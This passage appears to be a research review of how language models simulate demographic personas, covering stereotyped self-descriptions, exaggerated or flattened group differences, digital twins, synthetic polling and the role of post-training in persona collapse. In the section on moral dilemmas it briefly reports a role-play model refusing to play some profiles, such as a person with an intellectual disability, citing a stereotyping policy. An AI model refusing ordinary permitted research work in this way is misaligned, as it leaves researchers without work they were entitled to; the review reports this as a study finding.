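Names and interviews both made the models treat the groups more equally. Lutz and colleagues measured inequality as the standard deviation of the number of marked words across groups. For self-descriptions by Llama 3.3 70B, their regression estimate is 14.3 when the prompt uses a label and a direct instruction. It falls to 8.4 with a name instead of the label, 9.0 with an interview instead of the instruction, and 3.1 with both, assuming the two effects add up. Names and interviews also nearly eliminated the switching to other languages.

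The survey answers make names look less useful. The most accurate model, OLMo 2 7B, was on average 0.14 away from the real groups' answers when the prompt used a label and a direct instruction, where random answers would be 0.25 away. The interview format with a label reduced this to 0.12, but the interview format with a name left it at 0.14. (Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B did worse than random answers.)

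Using a name may produce fewer marked words because it identifies the persona's group less clearly than stating the group outright. Lutz and colleagues chose surnames that US census data associates with each group, but the models sometimes turned "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", meant to be a Black American, into a man from Paris. If the model doesn't infer the intended race, the persona won't sound like a stereotype of that group, but it won't represent the group either. So fewer marked words don't prove that a persona is better.

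### When is a group difference a caricature?

The main reply to all these studies is that some group differences are real, and a persona set without them would be wrong too. More Middle Eastern women than white women wear a hijab. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson chose their political questions because real Americans' answers to them vary with identity. Even in *A Tale of Two Identities*, the Asian participants' own marked words included "math" and "anime", which would look like a stereotype if a model had written them. (With only 26 Asian participants, one or two enthusiasts might account for it.)

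Lutz and colleagues set a different standard for each task. They want simulated survey answers to differ between groups as much as real people's answers do, but they don't think self-descriptions should be distinguishable by race or gender, because there is little evidence that real ones are. This is a sensible default, but counting marked words can't show whether it is correct.

Suppose that 10% of Asian Americans mention their heritage when describing themselves, compared with 5% of white Americans. In 1,000 descriptions from each group, "heritage" appears 100 times and 50 times. Leaving out the prior, the z-score is ln(100/50) / √(1/100 + 1/50) = 4.0, well above the threshold of 1.96, so "heritage" would be a marked word even in an accurate persona set. It would also be a marked word, with a z-score of 16.9, in a set where 60% of the Asian personas mention it. The second set is a caricature,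 but showing this requires comparing its 60% with the human figure of 10%.

A caricature exaggerates a difference between groups, or gives everyone in a group a trait that only some of them have. It can also bring up an identity where real members wouldn't, as with the blind persona and the border. Detecting any of these problems requires real members' answers to the same questions. *Marked Personas* has none for most of its groups, and Lutz and colleagues have them for the survey but not for the self-descriptions.

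The other two studies do have them, and both found exaggeration. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson report in an appendix that the models' answers differed more between identities than even the outsiders' imitations did. But neither study gives a usable figure for how much the models exaggerate the differences.

Chen and colleagues do give such figures for survey answers. In their US data, the typical gap between groups was 2.3 times as large among people simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.6 as among real people. In their international data, real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 percentage points on whether the government should provide for everyone, while the simulated people differed by 74. In half of the US comparisons, the most extreme group in Sonnet's answers was also not the most extreme group among real people. That mistake is easy to make when groups give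 similar answers, but a model that only exaggerated real differences should usually get the right group. These comparisons cover education, region and politics as well as race and sex, so they show that models caricature groups in general, not minorities in particular.

Readers can't always tell real differences from false ones by looking at the profiles. In the personality experiment by Amidei and colleagues, high neuroticism scores produced more women, and high psychoticism scores produced more people in creative jobs. Research supports both links. High psychoticism scores also produced more non-binary people, a link that research doesn't support. A non-binary artist among the high-psychoticism personas therefore combines a real association with an apparently invented one, and readers can't tell from the profile which is which.

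### Newer models

Recent models do very well on standard bias tests, with Claude Opus scoring 99.7% on one, but those tests mostly measure whether a model recognizes a stereotype. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) examined what models write, using about 650,000 short stories in ten languages from 23 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character and left the rest to the model. The researchers recorded an association when another trait was at least twice as common among characters with the fixed trait as in the model's stories overall, and 247 people in Britain judged which associations were harmful stereotypes.

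Each of the 23 models produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations. All of them tended to give non-binary characters jobs in the arts, and 12 linked Jewish characters with finance. More capable models did no better. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters didn't.

These stories have the same limitation as marked words, because they are compared with the model's other stories rather than with real people. A pattern found this way can therefore be accurate. For example, farm workers in the stories mostly live in the countryside, as real farm workers do. Le Jeune and colleagues also asked their raters whether each pattern was common in reality, but the answers only show what the raters believe.

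When models rate a group instead of speaking as one of its members, they can also be harsher than people are. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, by Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, compared five open models with 193 human raters on 50 groups. The models rated Black, gay and transgender women more negatively than the people did, and straight white men more positively. Some of the gap could come from people hiding their prejudices, but the flattering self-descriptions don't mean that a model will rate the same groups kindly.

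How much a model exaggerates may depend on whether it answers as a person or predicts what that person would say. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) tested both with GPT-4o mini and a Llama model. When the models answered as a persona, a classifier mostly couldn't tell the groups apart, except on personality. When the models predicted a group's answers, the classifier was right more than 90% of the time in several domains, and the groups were much easier to tell apart than groups of real people. Chen and colleagues asked the model to "predict how this specific person would answer", so their wording may explain some of the exaggeration they found.

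In *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer using the profiles of 2,000 real survey respondents, divided into three socioeconomic groups. They measured how distinct the groups were with the silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and 1 when they are completely separate. The score was −0.02 for the real respondents and 0.19 for the personas, so the simulated groups were somewhat more distinct than the real ones, which overlapped almost entirely.

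None of these 2026 studies repeats the comparison with outsiders' imitations, so the evidence for misportrayal still comes from 2023 models. The newer evidence on exaggeration is also mixed. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that personas from different groups often gave very similar answers even when the human groups' answers differed substantially.

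## Do different personas give different answers?

Language models usually change their answers when the persona changes, but the answers rarely differ the way real people's do. In one study, personas assigned different personalities differed from each other much more than real people do, while personas with opposite politics gave almost the same moral judgements.

### A personality questionnaire

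Xiao and colleagues measured persona collapse in that study. They drew 2,000 random combinations of 26 attributes, including age, country, income, hobbies, criminal record and personality. They removed 856 that were incomplete or contradictory, such as a five-year-old accountant. Eight models played the remaining 1,144 personas in three tasks: a 44-item personality questionnaire, 131 moral dilemmas and a self-introduction. Only the questionnaire had human answers for comparison, which came from 2,058 Americans in the Twin-2K-500 dataset.

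Each profile gave the persona a low, neutral or high level of each of five personality traits. "Fidelity" is the rank correlation between these levels and the persona's scores on the questionnaire. "Trait gap" is Cohen's d between the personas assigned a high level and those assigned a low one. The last four models in the table had extra training for role-play.

| Model | Coverage | Dimension | Effective options (of 5) | Fidelity | Trait gap | Effective options, moral dilemmas |
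|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 14.4 | 3.69 | – | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 5.3 | 3.36 | 0.92 | 7.8 | 2.99 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.80 | 7.3 | 2.98 | 0.81 | 4.2 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.44 | 5.8 | 3.02 | 0.92 | 7.7 | 2.01 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.64 | 5.1 | 3.23 | 0.94 | 13.7 | 1.83 |
| CoSER-Llama 8B | 0.16 | 4.6 | 1.36 | 0.80 | 4.1 | 4.27 |
| CoSER-Qwen 32B | 0.56 | 4.6 | 2.35 | 0.92 | 9.6 | 1.95 |
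| HER 32B | 0.38 | 6.8 | 3.58 | 0.93 | 11.0 | 3.21 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 22.3 | 4.49 | 0.41 | 1.1 | 2.86 |

Every model's answers clustered more tightly than people's and differed in fewer independent ways, except those of MiniMax-M2-Her, which were varied but mostly fell outside the human range. CoSER-Llama was the most extreme, using only three of the five options and choosing the neutral one 84% of the time.

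Qwen3 4B's coverage of 0.80 is better than it looks, because even a fresh sample of 1,144 Americans would reach only about 0.89 if each person's neighbourhood extended to their fifth-nearest neighbour. The other models are well short of that. Adding personas barely helped, and extra role-play training reduced coverage from 0.47 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.16 for the CoSER model built on it, and from 0.64 for Qwen3 32B to 0.38 for HER.

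The models that followed the assigned personalities most faithfully also exaggerated them the most. All five models with fidelity above 0.9 had a trait gap of at least 7.7. Xiao and colleagues compare this with the much smaller personality differences between real groups, but that comparison makes the exaggeration look larger than it is. The human figures measure differences between groups such as men and women, whereas the personas differ on the very trait the questionnaire measures. If you sorted real people into thirds by their own extraversion scores, the top and bottom thirds would be about 4.1 standard deviations apart, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. By that standard, the gaps for Qwen3 4B and CoSER-Llama are about right, and the gap for Qwen3 32B is three times too large.

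Much of that exaggeration comes from personas with the same assigned level giving nearly the same answers. Answers run from 1 to 5, so the averages of two groups can't be more than 4 points apart. Qwen3 32B's extraverts and introverts are 13.7 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation among personas with the same level must be no more than about 4 / 13.7 = 0.3 points.

### How much of the collapse comes from the profiles?

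The personas didn't match the human sample they were compared with, because they came from six countries and the sample was American. Randomly combining attributes also produces some unusual personas. Xiao and colleagues argue that using an American reference makes their results conservative, because the whole world would be harder to cover. But a set of mostly non-American personas could miss some typical Americans without any fault in the model.

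The coarse personality levels may matter more. Five traits with three levels each allow 3⁵ = 243 personalities, so a model that followed the profiles perfectly would produce clumps, while real people can fall anywhere in between. A model that used only those five traits would also give answers that vary along about five dimensions, and the seven collapsed models had dimensions between 4.6 and 7.3. Some carelessness and inconsistency in real people's answers also raises the human figure of 14.4, and a simulation doesn't necessarily need to reproduce it.

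Xiao and colleagues partly address the mismatch by having Qwen3 32B answer using the profiles of the same 2,058 Americans. The people's own answers spread evenly across a two-dimensional map, while the model's formed separate clusters, so unusual or foreign personas were probably not the whole problem. But the comparison covers one model and includes only the map, without coverage or dimension scores. The mapping method, t-SNE, is designed to keep close neighbours together and often distorts larger distances, so the map is better evidence that the model's answers cluster than of how strongly they cluster.

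None of the eight models is a leading commercial one such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. The largest Qwen3 model had lower coverage and a much larger trait gap than the smallest, so size alone doesn't seem to fix the problem.

### The same models on moral dilemmas

The ranking changed completely when the models judged moral dilemmas. CoSER-Llama, which had answered almost every item on the personality questionnaire neutrally, used the widest range of answers of any model. Qwen3 4B had covered the human range best on personality, but it gave nearly uniform answers to the dilemmas, and all its personas agreed exactly on 17 of the 131. A researcher who had tested the models on only one task would have picked the wrong model for the other.

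CoSER-Llama's variety may partly be noise, though. Xiao and colleagues didn't repeat the dilemmas, but when they repeated the self-introductions, differences between personas accounted for just 28% of the variation in the model's writing style.

The personas' politics had essentially no effect on the moral judgements, explaining between 0.2% and 0.5% of the variation, depending on the model. With four political categories and 1,144 personas, chance alone would produce about 3 / 1,143 = 0.26%.

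The instruction to judge each dilemma as "an impartial, third-person observer" may have contributed to this result. The dilemmas were also personal disputes, and real liberals and conservatives may agree about who was in the wrong in most of them. Without human answers for comparison, it isn't clear how much the personas should have disagreed.

In the self-introductions, the models left out some attributes much more often than others. On average, 89% of the texts mentioned the persona's gender, 86% their country, 57% their politics, 30% their age and only 23% their social class. The figure for gender is probably too high, because the keywords for non-binary people included "they", which most long texts contain. A persona's job or neighbourhood can also suggest their class indirectly. Still, personas assigned different classes may show little class variation in the text they produce.

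HER refused to play some of the personas. It turned down one with an intellectual disability, citing a policy against stereotyping, and an accountant with no education, because the combination seemed contradictory. It added that high neuroticism and low agreeableness might not suit an accounting career. If refusals like these are common, personas that a model rejects as implausible will be missing from the results even though they are in the set.

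### Do 500 answers make a persona more individual?

Richer profiles might solve these problems. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested this with digital twins, personas that each represent one real person. They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Each twin's profile contained its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, about 128,000 characters.

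Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the range of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. The correlation is between the twins' and the people's answers to the same question.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
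| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 75% is less impressive than it sounds. In the same table, a model given no information about the person achieved 88% of the twins' improvement over random answers. Always choosing the midpoint of a continuous scale would also score 75% if people's answers were evenly spread.

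The detailed profiles look better on correlation, which they raised from 0.145 to 0.197. But at 0.197, the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation among people (0.197²). The European profiles of Suchecki and Florès did only slightly better.

The correlation is 0.080 even when the model is given no information about the person. This is probably because some of the studies were experiments in which different people saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers can change with the version.

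The twins weren't very accurate about the average person either. Their average answer was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the human average, which is about as accurate as averaging the answers of eight people chosen at random (1 / 0.352² ≈ 8; Peng and colleagues round this to ten). Adding more twins wouldn't help much, because most of this error is bias rather than chance.

Some earlier results look much better. Peng and colleagues cite a study that built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. The twins matched participants' answers to the General Social Survey 85% as well as participants matched their own answers when asked again. The study also reported a much higher correlation, but calculated it across questions for each person rather than across people for each question. Nearly everyone likes holidays more than dental appointments, so a twin that gives the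 national average for both will correlate well with almost anybody. Testing whether twins capture the differences between people requires comparing people on the same question.

Peng and colleagues list five distortions: too little individuality, stereotyping, unequal accuracy across groups, ideological bias and excessive rationality. According to a Ukrainian news summary, InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026), the digital twins ran on GPT-4.1 and were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political and religious views. According to the same summary, they were also more trusting than their human counterparts, more comfortable with hiring by algorithm, and less likely to fall for trick questions. If a safety team used twins like these to test whether a chatbot misleads people, it would probably underestimate how many people the chatbot misleads.

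### Simulated opinion polls

In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center found that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. The twins exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal when people were more divided. In an earlier summary of the research, Pew also noted that AI estimates represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones.

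The polling company Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the outcome, has published figures for a similar test. In Morris's *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, the average error ranged from 4 to 23 percentage points depending on the model, and the average error for demographic groups was 8 points. FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes further results from the same work, with errors reaching 15 points for Black respondents' disapproval of Donald Trump and 30 points for Pacific Islanders. Few polls reach many Pacific Islanders, so part of that 30-point error may come from the human figure. Even the best model overstated disapproval of Trump, and it almost never answered "don't know", while about 3% of people did.

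Simulations do much better in some other tests, usually when the goal is an overall total:

- **Probabilities instead of single answers.** Chen and colleagues also asked the models how likely a person with each profile was to choose each option. On US social attitudes, the combined estimates came very close to the real distribution. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for ones with no overlap, was between 0.011 and 0.023, compared with 0.056 to 0.090 when the models gave one answer per person.
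- **Trust in Chile.** González-Bustamante and Verelst (2025), in *Emulating Public Opinion*, compared 189,696 simulated respondents with a Chilean survey and found an accuracy above 0.90 on questions about trust. Other questions went less well. How impressive 0.90 is depends on how divided Chileans are about trust.
- **Consumer research.** *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4o reached 90.2% of the attainable correlation with human ratings. The same study didn't consistently reproduce the patterns by gender, region and ethnicity.
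- **The 2026 midterms.** In 14 US Senate races, synthetic polls missed the margin between the two main candidates by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* In terms of each candidate's share of the vote, that is about 4 points against 3.

The Senate result is the most encouraging of these, because the models couldn't have memorized election results that didn't exist yet. But a forecast based only on how each state usually votes might have done about as well, so it isn't clear how much the personas contributed.

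The single-answer prompt makes an accurate total harder to reach because a model that gives the most likely answer for each person overstates the majority's share, as with the gender of workers. A model that reports probabilities can avoid this.

### Are the differences between groups too small or too large?

An October 2026 study seems to contradict the evidence that models exaggerate group differences. Rachel Banawa of the Nielsen Norman Group, a user experience (UX) consultancy, put a question about terminology to 604 professionals and 120 simulated ones from a commercial platform. Pipeline Mag's *Synthetic Users Match the Headline and Get the Segments Wrong* (2026), an AI-written article, summarizes the results. About 70% of the people and 84% of the simulated respondents used UX terms. But among product managers, the figures were 44% and 93%. The people gave more than 50 different labels,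 and the simulated respondents gave about a dozen. Banawa concluded that synthetic data may understate the differences between groups.

The simulated product managers differed less from the overall average than the real ones did, and in the wrong direction. The real ones were 26 points below the average, while the simulated ones were 9 points above it.

Chen and colleagues had reported the opposite in July, with gaps between groups typically two to four times too large. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Banawa asked one question and compared job roles, while Chen and colleagues asked 26 questions about attitudes and compared groups by traits such as politics, education and country. And a model that always gives the likeliest answer can produce both errors, as these invented numbers show:

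| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, real support | 45% | 55% | 10 points |
| Question 1, simulated support | 0% | 100% | 100 points |
| Question 2, real support | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| Question 2, simulated support | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The model correctly identifies the more common answer in every group, but its responses show a huge divide that doesn't exist on one question and miss a real divide on the other. This would also explain why Pew found both exaggerated differences and nearly universal answers. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues still found too strong a link between demographics and answers when they asked for probabilities.

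Relying too heavily on one trait can have the same effect. Suppose Democrats and Republicans differ by 30 points on a question, and two religious groups with the same mix of parties differ by 20. If a model bases its personas' answers on party alone, and 95% of Democrats but only 5% of Republicans say yes, the party gap grows to 90 points and the religious gap disappears. Whether this simulation exaggerates or flattens group differences depends on which groups the researcher compares.

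The figure of two to four times may also be too high. Chen and colleagues measured the real gaps on thousands of people but the simulated gaps on only about 100 profiles per question, and small groups differ by chance. If exactly half of the people at each of five education levels agreed with a statement, a perfect simulation with 20 profiles per level would still show an average gap of about 26 points between the levels that agreed most and least. Chen and colleagues count a divide as invented when the real gap is at most 10 points and the simulated gap is at least 25, so chance could explain some of the 28% of cross-cultural comparisons in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented one. It can't explain the largest errors, such as the 74-point gap between education levels.

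Two later studies found that the direction of the error varies. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten US and Canadian surveys on seven topics. The models exaggerated group differences on some topics and shrank them on others, and they rarely identified which groups differed the most. Their answers for each group were less accurate than using the survey's overall average for every group. The models were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

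*Necessary for What?* (2026) found that models made groups look more alike overall. The models kept differences in people's circumstances but reduced or reversed differences in their attitudes, especially by religion and ethnic origin. This seems to conflict with Ratto, who found that models erased differences in people's experiences, such as their access to services, while widening other differences by education, sex and race. Differences in the surveys, prompts or models could explain the disagreement.

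A model's answers may depend on demographic traits that don't affect real people's answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) describes a test that changes one demographic field in a profile at a time. Changing any field changed the models' answers, sometimes in ways that the human data didn't support. A 2024 study cited in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* compared statistical relationships in simulated and human survey data and found that 48% of the coefficients differed significantly. Of those, 32% (about 15% of all coefficients) had the opposite sign.

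A researcher therefore can't correct a persona set by shrinking every group difference by the same factor. That would improve the exaggerated differences, but it would make the flattened ones even smaller and leave the reversed ones reversed.

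## Why do personas converge?

Post-training is the best-tested explanation for why differently described personas give similar answers, but it can't be the only one. Profiles also leave out most of what makes people differ, so the answering model has to fill in the rest.

### Thin profiles

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, analysed ten datasets in which people had rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony. The raters' recorded traits, which were mostly demographic but included attitudes or media habits in a few datasets, explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation in the ratings.

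These figures slightly understate how useful the traits are, because they include variation between texts, and a rater's age can't explain why one tweet is ruder than another. Among people rating the same text, the traits explain roughly 1% to 15% of the disagreement. Votes are much more predictable. In the 2012 US presidential election, traits that included people's attitudes explained 72% of the variation in votes.

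If profiles explain 10% of the variance in people's answers, the other 90% is variance among people who share a profile. That 90% disappears if the answering model gives each profile its average answer. The standard deviation of the personas' answers is then √0.10, or about 32%, of the human figure, even if the model gets every average right.

A model can produce a varied set even when the profiles leave out a lot of information. If it drew each answer at random from the answers that people with that profile give, the set would be as varied as the population, even if every profile were blank, though the model would predict individuals very poorly. So thin profiles make a set too uniform only if the model also tends to give typical answers.

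Hu and Collier also tested how well models use the traits they are given. For each of 21 questions from an election survey, they gave the models two sets of traits and compared the models' predictions with a linear regression. The best open model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 2, captured about 81% of the variation that the regression explained, even though the regression was fitted to real answers and the model had no examples. But when the traits explained less than 10% of the variation, the models' predictions often explained none of it.

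In the digital-twin study by Peng and colleagues, giving the language model more than 500 earlier answers per person helped only slightly, so missing information may not be the whole problem. Either those answers still leave out what matters, or the model uses them poorly. Fitting a statistical model to the same answers and testing it on people it hasn't seen could show which. If it predicted much better than the twins did, the answers contained useful information that the language model failed to use.

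### What post-training does to variety

Varied answers can come from personas that hold different views or that all waver between the same views. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, distinguished these cases by asking each simulated person twice which colour they associate with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation". If one person's two colours differ as much as the colours of two different people, the population is in effect one person answering repeatedly.

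The score is the difference between these two distances, divided by √2 and averaged over 199 words. Real people scored 15.8, and all the models scored far lower. Models trained on human or AI preferences scored about 0.5 lower than their counterparts without that training, which explains only a small part of the gap between models and people. Adding scrambled, irrelevant text to the prompt increased variety more than adding a demographic persona did, so some of the variety from personas may be little more than noise.

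Murthy and colleagues tested only small models, and nearly all of the "non-aligned" ones had already been trained on example answers to follow instructions. The one true base model, which had pretraining but no post-training, gave too many unusable answers. The study therefore measures the effect of preference training, but not how much variety the earlier instruction training had already removed.

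Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, compared base models with their post-trained versions. They asked each model 200 times to pick an outcome from a stated distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B. With post-training, the average total variation distance from the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B.

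Two further tests suggest that extra training in general is not the cause. Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trillions more tokens of pretraining but no instruction training, scored 0.17, slightly better than its base model. Jang and colleagues also took the difference in weights between a base model and its post-trained version and added varying amounts of it to the base model. The more they added, the worse the model sampled, and at 125% it did worse than the released post-trained version.

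Studies that followed open models through post-training disagree about which stage reduces variety the most. Jang and colleagues ran one of these studies. Of the other two, *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the variety of poems, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured variety of meaning across 15 tasks.

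| Stage | OLMo 2, sampling error | Tulu 3 70B, variety of poems | Olmo 3 Think, variety left | Olmo 3 Instruct, variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.24 | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| After example answers | 0.32 | 21% | 38% | 62% |
| After preference training | 0.41 | 11% | 34% | 39% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.44 | – | 38% | 34% |

Zhang and colleagues blame the people who rate answers for preference training. People tend to like familiar text, so a typical answer gets a higher rating than an unusual one that is just as good. They write the reward for an answer y as

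reward(y) = true quality(y) + α · log P(y)

where P(y) is the base model's probability of giving that answer and α is the strength of the bias. Preference training balances the reward against a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. Among equally good answers, the trained model's probabilities are then proportional to

P(y)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which favours the common answers. Suppose a base model gives three equally good answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. With γ = 2, the shares become 78%, 20% and 2%. With γ = 5, the first answer gets 97%.

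To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, and found that raters considered the more typical answer more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the base model. But Zhang and colleagues calculated them with the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The estimates therefore support the direction of the effect, but can't be used in the formula to predict its size.

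Typicality bias also can't explain most of the loss of variety in their own Tulu 3 results, because 25 of the 35 points were lost before preference training began.

Karouzos and colleagues point to the example answers instead. The Think version of Olmo 3 learned from about 2.3 million answers written by only two other models, and lost 62% of its variety at that stage. The Instruct version learned from a broader mix and lost 38%, but it started from the already narrowed Think model, so the difference may not be due to the example answers alone. Versions that skipped both earlier stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety. Their training mostly rewarded maths, code and following instructions, so this result doesn't rule out training on people's preferences as a cause.

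Losing variety isn't always bad. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers on one set of Python problems, 38% of the loss remained, so most of the lost variety had come from mistakes. Questions about values have no answer key, so it is much harder to tell which part of the loss matters. For Think, variety fell by 78% on questions from PRISM.

None of these before-and-after comparisons used personas. Jang and colleagues did test personas with GPT-4o, which gave the same answer all 50 times for 57% of 100 combinations of persona and survey question. Each profile contained only six demographic traits, so it fits many people who disagree with one another. Such consistency would be fine if the profile described one real person.

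When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe the public's answers rather than play personas, the distance from the real distribution fell from 0.46 to 0.22. The model could evidently represent more of the variety of opinion than its personas showed. But OpenAI hasn't released a base version of GPT-4o, so this test can't show that post-training caused the problem.

Post-training doesn't always leave a model too uniform. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than their target, depending on the model and dataset, which fits the scattered personality answers of MiniMax-M2-Her. Step-by-step reasoning doesn't seem to cause convergence, since Qwen3 32B's personas covered the same share of the human range when Xiao and colleagues turned it off.

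### Models that resemble one another

Using several answering models adds less variety if the models resemble one another, and Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that they do. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests based on real users' queries and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Between two different models, the average similarity was 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" to advertise a phone case.

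These numbers are less alarming than they look. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead uses answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their median similarity is already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceed 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' study, 61% of pairs did, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, so the excess is real but only two- or threefold.

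Neither study has a human baseline. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample of 15 models, 80.5% of the metaphors about time compared it to a river, but people have also made that comparison since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers to three of the requests but discarded them because they suspected AI had written most of the submissions.

For a persona set, it matters more whether models make the same errors than whether they use the same phrases. Suppose that several models estimate public support for a policy, that their errors have the same variance σ², and that the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. Averaging k models leaves an error variance of

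σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With five models and unrelated errors, the typical error falls by 55%. If ρ is 0.7, it falls by only 13%, and no number of extra models can get it past 16%. (The 0.7 is invented. Embedding similarity measures something else, and one can't substitute it for ρ.)

There is some evidence that models from different companies share errors. In *Tastes without distinction* (2026), simulated respondents overstated the popularity of 10 of the 17 music genres with OpenAI, 14 with DeepSeek and 13 with Anthropic. The share who liked gospel was 62 percentage points too high with DeepSeek and 49 with Anthropic, so an equal mix of the two would still be about 56 points too high.

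On other traits, models differ greatly, as Amidei and colleagues found with gender. Mixing personas from such models would add variety, but the resulting set would match a real population only by chance.

It isn't clear why models resemble one another. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share sources of data or train on text generated by other models, but most companies don't publish enough about their training for anyone to check this.

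### Outsiders' accounts and unpleasant characters

Outsiders may have written most of the training text about some groups. Suppose sighted people wrote 80% of the passages about blind people, and 60% of those passages dwell on not being able to see, compared with 10% of the passages blind people wrote. A model that reproduced this text faithfully would dwell on it in 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50% of its answers, five times as often as blind people do.

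This would explain why Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that models often answered more like outsiders to a group than like its members. But they compared finished models with people and didn't vary the training text, so the explanation remains a plausible guess. It also explains caricature better than sameness, since the models' portrayals of white men varied too little as well.

Safety training may also make personas converge. Developers train models to be helpful and inoffensive, which could easily remove rude, bigoted or miserable people from a persona set. Xiao and colleagues cite work that found a single direction in a model's internal activity that controls its helpful-assistant character and predicts when the model drifts out of a persona. The cheerful life stories that models write, the personas that HER refused to play and the excessive love of gospel all fit this explanation.

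Murthy and colleagues estimated how likely a population was to hold more than one concept of the same thing. For people, the probability was 0.69 for politicians and 0.43 for animals, but most models showed no such difference. Murthy and colleagues speculate that alignment training targets politics in particular.

However, each of these results has other possible explanations. For example, a model that answers yes when asked if it likes gospel may tend to answer yes to questions in general. None of these studies compared the same model with and without safety training.

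### How to tell the causes apart

Most of these causes can act both when a model writes the profiles and when it answers as the personas. They have the least effect on the choice of who is in the set. If the traits come straight from a census or survey, a language model can't narrow them unless the researcher uses one to filter the profiles.

| Possible cause | Step where it acts | What researchers have tested | What is still only plausible |
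|---|---|---|---|
| Thin profiles | Writing, with the loss appearing in the answers | How much traits explain, and whether longer profiles help | That enough detail would restore human variety |
| Post-training | Writing and answering | Models before and after it, without personas | That it causes most of persona collapse |
| Similar models | Writing and answering, if a researcher mixes models | Similarity of open-ended answers | That the models share most of their errors about people |
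| Outsiders' accounts | Writing and answering | Whether answers resemble those of outsiders | That the training text is the reason |
| Safety training | Writing and answering | Nothing directly | That it removes unpleasant or sensitive characters |

The most useful experiment would have base models play personas. Xiao and colleagues left base models out because they don't reliably follow instructions to play a persona. But the GPT-3 model that Argyle and colleagues used had no assistant training, and it did well by continuing a first-person backstory. A half-finished interview should also work, because the model would only have to continue it.

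A researcher could take real survey respondents, write a short and a long profile for each from their own answers, and give both to every released stage of an open model such as Olmo 3, collecting 20 answers per question. If short profiles are the main cause of convergence, the long ones should spread the personas further apart at every stage, including the base model. If post-training is the cause, repeated answers for the same short profile should become more alike from stage to stage. Adding a second family of models would show whether the base models already make the same errors or start to agree only after post-training.

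Those runs don't use a model to write profiles, so testing that step would also require profiles written by several models, with the same model answering for every profile.

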